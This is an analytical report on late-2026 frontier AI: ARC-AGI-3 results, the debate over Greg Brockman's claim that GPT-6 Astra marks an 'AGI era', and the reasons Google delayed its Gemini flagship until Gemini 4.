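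The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reacted similarly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive and was pleased that Astra built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. Nobody knew how robust the ability was. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to run into trouble on open-ended tasks.

Another reason for caution is that you can't tell from a high score alone how much a model learned during the game and how much it brought from training. ARC Prize believes that AI companies' models had been trained on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' number codes for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. A company could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3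 and train on them. ARC Prize did not accuse OpenAI of doing this, and it made the hidden games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit.

### Later scores near 100%

Astra's lead didn't last long. By mid-November, Google and Anthropic also had models near the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% |
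| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

ARC Prize gives one score per model on that page and doesn't name the harness for any of these five. Astra's entry is its adapter score, so the later ones may well be adapter scores too. Leaving out the harness falls short of ARC Prize's promise to label each result. The page also lists Astra's 99.95% in the same column as Sol's 7.78%, which could lead readers to repeat the mistake that spread in September.

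The missing labels also make the lower scores hard to interpret. xAI's Grok 4.7 is listed at 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Those models may be far worse at unfamiliar games than the leaders, but Sol also scored poorly until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

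## What Greg Brockman said about AGI and how it was received

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), on the same day that ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. He closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and several news sites put the line in their headlines. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and OpenAI has used more than one.

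### What he said at the briefing

Reporters quoted different parts of the briefing, but their accounts are consistent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) has his plainest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Constantin, who relied on the Washington Post, Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

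He was vaguer about which model counted as AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him imagining people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI began. He expected the answer to be "about this time" and added, "I think it might be about this model."

Forlini reported that Brockman had once predicted AGI would arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He considered it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI, though by the same logic someone could reasonably pick a slightly earlier or later model.

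Brockman had expressed similar views before the briefing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he calls AGI "this blurry thing" and says OpenAI had at first imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". In an interview transcript that the site Versolexis had reposted by April, he expected a jagged form of AGI, much better at some tasks than others, within the next couple of years. If Astra qualifies as AGI, it arrived early by that forecast.

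### Was OpenAI declaring that it had built AGI?

Brockman's remarks were not a formal declaration of AGI. When a reporter asked him whether they were, he said AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". The Indian broadcaster NDTV pointed out that OpenAI's own documents on Astra cover its abilities, safety measures and cybersecurity risks but don't formally declare AGI.

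Some coverage reported this less precisely. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era* that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI. Constantin wrote that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualified as AGI, although the article quotes him as saying "I think we're there", next to the invitation to readers to decide for themselves.

Still, Brockman's opinion is harder to separate from OpenAI's position than it seems. He is the company's president, he was speaking at its launch event, and he ended on a sentence that reporters were certain to quote. His remarks gave OpenAI the publicity of an AGI announcement without the company having to defend a claim that it had built AGI.

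Another OpenAI executive seems to have been less sure. On 6 September, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (roughly, "OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") reported that the executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's "we're there" unless the two meant different things by AGI.

### The contract term that used to depend on AGI

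OpenAI pays a share of its revenue to Microsoft, its partner and investor. Under the old terms, those payments would have ended once OpenAI officially reached AGI. The newsletter Tech Trenches reports that the two companies amended the deal on 27 April 2026. The payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The 2023 version of the contract reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches takes this from a TechCrunch article, which relied on The Information, so the exact wording is uncertain. The test makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because whether a system passed would depend on its sales rather than its ability. It makes more sense as a way to decide when Microsoft had earned enough from its investment.

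Tech Trenches notes that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the amendment, but acknowledges that the order of the dates doesn't prove a motive. The timing is an odd reason for suspicion, because OpenAI would have saved money by declaring AGI under the old terms, and that would have been a much better reason to distrust the claim.

The amendment did remove a check on premature claims of AGI, though. Microsoft stood to lose its payments if OpenAI reached AGI, so it had good reason to dispute such a claim. Since April, Brockman has been able to say OpenAI has reached AGI without a business partner demanding proof.

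OpenAI had other reasons to want attention. In June it confirmed that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. Tech Trenches mentions both only as context, which seems right, because a company about to sell shares wants good publicity whether or not its claims are true.

### What Altman had said two days earlier

Sam Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources, according to Information Age. The description of the episode, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, lists "reaching AGI" among the subjects. Sources' *Trailer* gives the episode's release date as 1 September, two days before Brockman's briefing.

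Altman hadn't entirely stopped using the term AGI. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)).

He had gone back and forth about AGI for some time. Early in 2025 he suggested that it was imminent, but that August he said the term wasn't useful (Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025)). The same month, he described GPT-5 as "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but held back from calling it AGI because it did not keep learning after release (The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025)). In a later podcast interview, covered by Windows Central, he suggested that AGI might already have gone "whooshing by".

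Altman and Brockman agree that the term AGI has no settled meaning. Brockman concludes that people may apply it to Astra if they want to, while Altman concludes that it isn't worth arguing about. Both positions are defensible, but it is awkward for one company to take both in the same week, because if AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, then ending a product launch with it was marketing.

### The definitions

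The dispute is easier to follow with the competing definitions side by side:

| Where it comes from | What it requires | How Astra compared in September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Nobody had shown that it met this, and the available scores suggest it didn't |
| OpenAI, on other occasions | AI systems that are generally smarter than humans | Too vague to test |
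| ARC Prize | The ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Excellent on one narrow kind of learning |
| Altman, August 2025 | Among other things, learning continuously after release | Only through notes and saved context |
| Microsoft contract, 2023, as reported | Systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit | No longer matters |

Forlini paraphrased OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers only *most* such work, which is a far easier standard to meet.

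Brockman did not define AGI in any of the published accounts of the briefing. The closest he came was in the Stratechery interview, where he said the real question was whether a system can learn from you and adapt to what you need. That is a reasonable thing to want from AI, but it doesn't include a test. Earlier in the interview, he praised the computing pioneer Alan Turing for recognising in 1950 that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing it with something measurable, which was whether a person could tell a machine from a human in conversation. Brockman did the reverse with AGI by choosing a vaguer standard than the fairly concrete one in the charter.

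### Does Astra meet the definition in OpenAI's charter?

The best argument for Brockman's claim about AGI starts with computer use. Until recently, an AI agent could use a piece of software only if a programmer had written a connector for it, and many programs offer no way to build one. Astra can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard like a person, which Brockman calls "almost this universal connector". In principle, it could work on any office job that people do through a screen, without anyone adapting the software first. That is a real gain in generality, and it explains why he tied AGI to a feature that sounds mundane.

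Franzen reported that on part of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7% and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Brockman described Astra's speed at such work as "often" superhuman. That may well be true of individual steps, but these figures compare Astra only with an older model, so they don't show whether it does the work faster or better than a person.

AutomationBench tests business workflows, so it is closer to what the charter describes. In OpenAI's launch materials, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 13.3% for Sol. The size of the gain depends on the test set-up (Anthropic's table had Sol at 19.6%), but it is large either way. Artificial Analysis reported a similar figure for Astra, counting only workflows that the model fully completed.

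So Astra failed to finish more than half of these workflows correctly. If office workers can do most of them, Astra does not outperform humans at this kind of work. But neither company published a human score, and some of the tasks may be hard enough, or the instructions unclear enough, that many employees would fail them too. Without human results on the same tasks, Astra's reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents, also doesn't show whether it makes more mistakes than people do.

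A much higher score wouldn't have settled the question either. Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can describe in writing and grade reliably, not a sample in proportion to what people are paid to do, which "most economically valuable work" would require. Tests made of separate tasks also miss most of the other things a job involves, such as finding out what needs doing, working with colleagues and handling the consequences of earlier decisions.

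OpenAI does have a test designed with economic value in mind, GDPval, which it published in September 2025 and which consists of tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic and Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI had left it out of the Astra launch, and Tech Trenches didn't find it in the system card either. Tech Trenches cautions that the missing score doesn't disprove AGI and that even a high one would not have proved it.

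OpenAI's omission of GDPval looks worse because Astra scored lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of the test. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving GDPval out, such as considering it outdated. But Brockman was welcoming the AGI era on the basis of Astra, which showed no progress over Sol on the best available measure of the work described in the charter.

A simpler objection is that Astra can do very little of the physical work done by nurses, electricians, cooks and builders, and a great deal of that work is economically valuable. Brockman's supporters could reply that the charter was always about mental work, or that robots will do the physical work later. But the charter has no exception for physical work, and even if it did, the evidence from office work wouldn't show that Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI.

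Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, has a more basic complaint. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asked why it should define intelligence at all. If economic value defines AGI and AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work may shrink as a share of the economy, which would leave an unchanged model further from AGI.

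### Does it meet ARC Prize's?

ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of learning, which avoids the problem of wages. Its definition considers both the range of skills a system can acquire and how efficiently it acquires them. Astra was extremely efficient in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer moves than people. But a set of puzzle games can't test whether a system can learn every skill a human can.

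Astra also did not meet ARC Prize's separate condition that a true AGI should need only the Standard harness, because it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

The 99.9% is also weak support for an AGI claim because an earlier system had a similar score. In August, Nvidia reported 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. TechRepublic noted that it had done this by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, a model that scored about 30% without them. If a near-perfect score were enough to show AGI, Nvidia's system would have qualified a month before Astra. The public games are a weaker test than the hidden ones that Astra solved, but few people would accept that the difference between the two tests separates AGI from ordinary software.

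### Does an AGI have to keep learning?

Altman's 2025 requirement is still the hardest one for Astra to meet, because these models don't learn on the job the way people do. A new employee gets better over months, but a model's weights stay fixed once the company releases it, so it can carry what it learns from one day to the next only as text or some other stored record.

Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes in a scratchpad is an implementation detail. He cares whether it learns and adapts. He added that notes had worked far better than almost anyone expected, and that two years earlier people would have insisted that models needed to read very long texts at once.

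The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support Brockman. Astra played far better when the software kept its earlier reasoning, even though its weights never changed, so a lot of learning can evidently happen outside the weights. But the Standard harness already let Astra keep written notes, and those were not enough. An experienced editor or negotiator also knows a lot that they couldn't write down for a successor, and a model that starts each job with the same weights and better notes may never acquire that kind of knowledge. Nobody has shown that it can't, but Brockman was too quick to treat the question as settled.

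### Those who agreed with him

The best-known supporter was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without defining the term. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and benefits when people believe that more computing power leads to AGI. Gary Marcus, the critic who had been impressed by Astra's performance in the games, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

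*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, makes a better case. It agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing but accepts the conclusion, arguing that a system can be general while being only just good enough at most things. It accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its example is Marcus, who helped develop one definition of AGI and then argued from a bet's list of ten requirements, several of which few humans could meet.

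This is a fair point about some critics. Software that can operate a computer, improve a result in number theory and draft a contract would have astonished people in 2018, and it's reasonable to ask how much more "general" has to mean. But the complaint doesn't apply to the two definitions that matter most here. OpenAI still uses the wording of its 2018 charter, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any model did well on it, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. "Barely competent" is also hard to reconcile with the charter's requirement that AI *outperform* people.

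### Those who saw progress, but not AGI

ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" in Astra's result, but not AGI. Its co-founder François Chollet had reacted similarly in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on an earlier ARC test. He called o3 a big milestone on the way to AGI but noted that it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024).

ARC Prize builds a new test whenever models beat the last one, so a sceptic could say it will always find a reason to wait before declaring AGI. The foundation openly describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so beating one shows that the gap isn't in what that test measures. This approach is sensible for research, but because the foundation never says in advance what result would be enough, it is poorly placed to tell anyone when AGI has arrived.

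Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was blunter, telling Information Age he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, given how uneven these models have been. Such failures would rule out AGI as Walsh meant it, which is matching all human cognitive abilities. But the charter only requires a system to do most paid work better than people, and a system could do that while failing some childish puzzles.

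Johnson does not think that Astra has achieved AGI either, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, though, without a stable definition nobody can confidently say either that it has or that it hasn't. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further and doubts that even humans have general intelligence. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday that was not about Astra, she said that people have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their environments. If she is right, "as general as a human" is not a clear standard for AGI.

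Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, tried to defend what Brockman had actually said. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), he settles on the term "proto-AGI" and reads the remark as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of what phones do today. In the same way, Astra could begin an AGI era without being AGI in the full sense.

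This is the most generous reading, and it fits Brockman's comments about looking back in a few years, but not the statement "we're there". It also turns the claim into a prediction about later models, which Astra's test results can't confirm. It is easier to accept Bauschard's advice to schools that they will have to change how they teach long before philosophers agree on whether to use the AGI label.

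### Those who saw marketing

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, thought Brockman had more or less admitted it. If no one can define AGI, and it no longer affects a contract, OpenAI risks nothing by using the word to promote a product. Siegler called this flippant and predicted that nothing would change overnight, that the announcement would feed a growing public backlash against AI, and that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era". The last prediction was nearly right, as Axios, VentureBeat, TechRepublic and Information Age all used some version of the phrase.

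Tech Trenches reached a similar conclusion from experience with the models. The programmer who writes it uses them on real software projects and finds that their answers read well but miss the one detail on which a fix depends. Tech Trenches argues that the launch scores come from closed problems with answer keys, and that customers should care whether they can hand over a piece of work and check the result. This is one programmer's account and doesn't cover Astra's performance in particular, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that even Astra's successor fell short of the standard it expects of an employee.

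Brockman may simply have said what he thinks, as he has been interested in AGI since before OpenAI existed. If OpenAI had planned an AGI campaign, it would presumably have put the claim in its launch post. Stratechery's interviewer found that post "very matter of fact" and full of practical uses, unlike the announcements of OpenAI's competitors. Brockman said the company deliberately thinks about whether to present AI as a tool or as something like a person. Siegler's observation that nothing would change overnight doesn't count against Brockman, who had just told reporters that AGI didn't come in one moment.

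But Brockman's sincerity isn't evidence that Astra is AGI. He could have named a definition and shown how Astra met it, and OpenAI's charter has a suitable one. He asked readers to decide for themselves, but OpenAI left out the test that would have helped them most.

Siegler thought another part of the briefing deserved the attention. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Siegler saw this as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. OpenAI gave few details, so it's unclear how much of the work the older models did. If that share keeps growing, it would matter more than whether anyone calls Astra AGI, and it should be easier to measure. ARC Prize is already considering how to test for it in its next benchmarks.

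## Why Google had no flagship to release

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small, cheap model that was good at coding, on Wednesday 2 September, the day between Anthropic's launch and OpenAI's. Google had promised its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but never released it to customers. It returned to the frontier with a different model, Gemini 4, which it announced on 30 September, almost four weeks after Astra came out.

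### Gemini 3.5 Pro and "Gemini 4 Pro"

Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world when Google released it in November 2025, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By the following summer, Google's newest Pro model on sale was 3.1 Pro. In a thread titled *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?* on Google's developer forum, a subscriber described it as "getting very outdated".

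Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on stage in May that the next flagship would arrive in June. On 21 July, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing with partners and would go on general release "as soon as it's ready". Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon" on 3 September, according to Shao's Fortune article *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

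SemiAnalysis reported on 7 August that Google had quietly cancelled 3.5 Pro. The report turned out to be right in effect, though it's unclear when Google made the decision.

Gemini 4 was a separate project from 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised but failed to release. In the July post, Google said it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Google had not announced a model called Gemini 4 Pro. Many users assumed the top version would have that name, and SemiAnalysis used it too, but the versions Google eventually released were called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

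### Four Flash models in 106 days

Google was releasing small models faster than ever:

| Model | Release | Price per million output tokens | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | $9.00 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $7.50 | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $3.75 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $3.75 | 89.2% |

The last column shows ARC Prize's own measurements on its older reasoning test, on which Fable 5.1 scored 90.0%. Google almost closed a 30-point gap on that test in six weeks while halving the price. The price of the last two models was introductory, so Google could still raise it.

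On the broader Intelligence Index, 3.8 Flash was Google's best model but ranked only tenth overall. Its best result was in coding. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, 3.8 Flash at high effort and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort both passed about 74% of runs. Shao reported that the error ranges overlapped, and that 3.8 Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus 5 cost $11.84.

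Gemini 3.8 Flash's tokens cost about 15% as much as Opus 5's, but it used more of them, so each task cost about 20% as much. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that the model "works harder" on difficult tasks, taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly. As a result, it cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at high effort, although the two had the same token prices. Google advised customers who cared most about efficiency to lower the effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

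Google also restricted its cybersecurity model, 3.8 Flash Cyber. It offered the model to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of important software through a programme called Fairwind, much as Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest hacking tools to vetted defenders. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of how well models fix security flaws, 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2%, compared with 47.8% for a leading frontier model that Google didn't name. Google said it had prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them.

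Gemini could therefore have suited a programmer on a budget very well that week, but anyone who wanted the most capable model available had no reason to choose it.

### Coding, and the candidates Google dropped

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Gemini 3.5 Pro wasn't good enough. Bloomberg reported on 16 July that Google was months behind schedule because it was still trying to improve the model, especially at coding (Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). According to Bloomberg's account in 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！* (roughly, "Google plunges 5%!"), Google had updated the training data in late June to fix the weakness, but the results were disappointing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 5% of its market value during the day's trading.

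The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, but their accounts are consistent. Pichai himself had acknowledged after the May conference that Google was behind in coding.

A flagship costs more to run than a small model, so customers will buy it only if it is clearly better. Each new Flash model raised the standard that 3.5 Pro had to meet, so a candidate that looked like a worthwhile improvement in May could have looked pointless by August.

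This explains why Google held the model back, but not why a company with so much money and so many researchers couldn't make a better one.

### Scarce computing power

Google has a shortage of AI chips even though it designs its own, called TPUs. It needs them to train new models, answer its users' questions and serve the customers of Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power. The company confirmed on its July earnings call that supply was constrained.

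The Journal's sources said changes to Flash models take less computing power than changes to Pro models, which lets several research teams try different ideas at the same time. Teams can run fewer experiments on a Pro model in the same period, so a chip shortage would slow 3.5 Pro more than Flash.

Google had some choice about how severe the chip shortage was. Kan and colleagues estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, in addition to those Anthropic already rented. The deal was excellent for Google's cloud business, but it meant that some of the chips Gemini researchers needed for experiments were training Claude instead.

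Gemini 4 probably took another share of Google's computing power. On the same earnings call, Pichai told analysts that Google had concentrated a large amount of computing power and effort on it, according to Zhang (2026) in *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (roughly, "Please line up to apologise to Gemini"). If 3.5 Pro was only slightly better than Flash and a much stronger generation was already in training, dropping 3.5 Pro made sense. Google never gave this explanation, but it fits the discarded candidates and the timing.

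The shortage is well documented, but it's harder to tell how much it delayed 3.5 Pro, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

### The demand for cheap models

Google had commercial reasons to favour Flash. In May, Pichai said that "companies are already blowing through their annual token budgets" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*). Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) argued in July that the competition had shifted from benchmark scores to offering the best model at the lowest price. Google's developer service was processing 22 billion tokens a minute by the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first.

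Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, in August, later said the team had focused more on Flash models during that period because it could improve them faster. He is better placed to know than an outsider, but his explanation is also a convenient way to describe falling behind.

The demand for cheap models explains why Google released so many of them, but not why it promised a flagship for June and then spent July testing it. It's also unclear whether the focus on cheap models was winning over developers. No Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*.

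### Morale and departures

That Axios article, published in July, blamed the delays partly on poor morale at DeepMind. It drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees. Some were upset by a deal Google signed in April that lets the US military use its AI, and several people had publicly resigned over it. Others said people were burnt out from always being a step behind competitors.

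DeepMind had lost important people. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, went to Anthropic. On 5 August Google reorganised the lab. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, gave up day-to-day management and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two more of Gemini's leaders, left with the senior engineers Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le to found a company called Discovery Loop.

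Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Those figures are a fair answer to the claim of a mass exodus, but they are a poor measure of the loss of a few people who knew how to train the best models, because they give Shazeer the same weight as a new graduate.

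Even so, this is one of the weaker explanations. Six people are too few to represent a large laboratory, and some of them described low morale as a result of Google's lag, so low morale can't have been the original cause. The August departures came after Google had missed its June date, and they didn't stop it from announcing Gemini 4 eight weeks later.

### Bureaucracy and rival teams

Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quotes at length from a Bloomberg report in which ten current and former Google employees described their frustrations. Google wants its models to work in Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products, so several layers of managers have a say before a release. One former employee said that getting every department to move in the same direction was like boiling an ocean.

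Bureaucracy alone doesn't explain much about why Google had no flagship to release. The company had the same sprawling product range when it released Gemini 3 Pro and when it shipped four Flash models in less than four months.

Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were each building their own AI coding tools. Two former employees said that competing factions had slowed Google co-founder Sergey Brin's efforts to move faster. According to 杨, some engineers believed that people should write the code, and Google at first restricted employees' use of Gemini on company code because it feared that secrets would end up in training data. Google later relaxed the rule, but by then it had missed many chances to learn from its own programmers.

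A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google also started late because it had been busy defending its search engine from ChatGPT and didn't make coding agents a priority. Google tried to catch up in 2026. By April it had a coding "strike team" with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved, and it said AI was writing 75% of its new code. This effort probably came too late to rescue a model due in June.

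Together, the reports suggest that Google started late on coding agents and then had too little spare computing power to catch up quickly with a large model. Low morale and slow approvals may have made things worse, but there is less evidence that either stopped the release.

### The case that Google had given up on the frontier

SemiAnalysis went much further than the newspapers. On 7 August, two days after the reorganisation, Kan and colleagues argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chances of building the world's best model again had "dropped to zero". They thought Google Cloud had won the internal fight over computing power.

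They estimated that Gemini's revenue was running at $12 billion a year. By the end of 2027, they expected Google Cloud to be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work and another $120 billion from selling TPUs. Cloud revenue had already grown by 82% in a year. They argued that Google's managers would therefore keep selling chips to Gemini's competitors, and that Gemini would fall further behind.

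They also thought Google lacked conviction. OpenAI and Anthropic bought as much computing power as they could because they believed AGI was coming, while Google signed long contracts that committed its chips to others. The authors concluded that any leader would fail in Google's slow and timid culture, after considering the view that new leaders might do better.

The account of Google Cloud's success was well founded, although the forecasts came from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The argument about Gemini was weaker, because a company can profit greatly from selling chips and still keep enough to train a very good model. Google planned to spend about $190 billion in 2026, largely on AI, and investors worried more that it was spending too much than that it had lost interest.

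Some of the supporting evidence was also weaker than it sounded. SemiAnalysis wrote that growth in Gemini's developer traffic had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, but traffic grew by 6 billion tokens a minute in each quarter. The percentage fell because the second quarter started from a larger total. The claim that 3.5 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a much older model, came from "industry chatter".

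### Did Gemini Flash help to improve itself?

In the launch post for 3.8 Flash, Google gave a more flattering explanation for its many Flash releases, saying that long-running agents had helped to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Shunyu Yao, a DeepMind researcher, called the model "one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

Shao points out that this claim, which was about the Gemini models themselves, was more direct than Google's earlier ones. In May Google had described a loop in which two agents built and played a game, and in August one in which three agents helped train a robotics model.

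Google's description could fit either an agent that runs tests overnight and suggests changes for a researcher to approve, or a system that redesigns its successor alone. Google also credited other innovations, including demanding cybersecurity training, but did not estimate how much each had contributed. Three releases in six weeks show that something was working well, though small models are quick to retrain in any case.

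Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head, was still making the argument in November, after Gemini had recovered. The headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) (roughly, "Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") gives his answer as RSI. If he's right, the months of small releases may have helped Google build the tools for its next big one. It's impossible to tell without an experiment comparing progress with and without the loops.

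### "I also want to feel the frontier"

While Claude and ChatGPT users tried new models, some Gemini users felt left out. TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* took its title from a Reddit thread. Other users joked that Google would cancel Gemini 4 Pro because of Astra, make everyone wait for 4.5 Pro and offer "another few Flash models" in the meantime. One blamed a lack of talent and said Google had reserved most of its computing power for Search and Apple.

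Many people disagreed. Some thought 3.8 Flash was excellent for its price, particularly at coding. Others stayed for features such as the close connection to Android phones and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents. One commenter advised subscribing to all three companies.

A developer on Google's forum had found a practical version of that advice, using Astra through OpenAI's Codex to set up complicated jobs and check the configuration, then handing the long-running work to 3.8 Flash. This saved the developer's limited Codex allowance and used up a large stock of free Google credits. Another forum member claimed to have got more done in two months with Codex than in a year with Gemini.

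These posts are a useful record of the mood, but people who write on a Gemini forum are unusually devoted or annoyed, so their comments can't show how most customers felt. Their theories about Google's staff and chips were guesses.

The most quoted insult came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on X, "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" Shao dates the post to the first week of September, after Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. But Axios quoted Wang saying "Gemini who?" in July, in response to that month's Flash models. He may have used the joke twice, or Fortune may have attached an old post to a new launch. Wang had some basis for the joke in September, because Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed every Google model on the Intelligence Index.

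### Gemini 4 arrives

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model less than a month after the Astra launch:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, for a small group of cybersecurity defenders |
| 13 October | Argon, for developers, businesses and consumers |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon announced |
| 10 November | Carbon, for developers, businesses and consumers |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the new fast model |
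| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon, between Hydrogen and Carbon |

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Argon as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Like OpenAI, Google gave its model to defenders first and took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. Defenders had Argon for 13 days before the public did, compared with about one day for Astra.

Google said Argon beat Astra on several benchmarks. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tried Argon found it lacking, a report Google called inaccurate (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The results Google later published seem to partly support both accounts. In the table on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page, Argon beats Astra in 6 of the 16 rows where both have scores, ties in 1 and loses in 9. It leads on business workflows, with 51.3% on AutomationBench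 to Astra's 41.4%, but trails on most of the coding tests.

Carbon was the model that brought Google back. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest, and scores from independent testers support the claim:

| Measure | Carbon | Argon | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5.0 | 59 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 65.2% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
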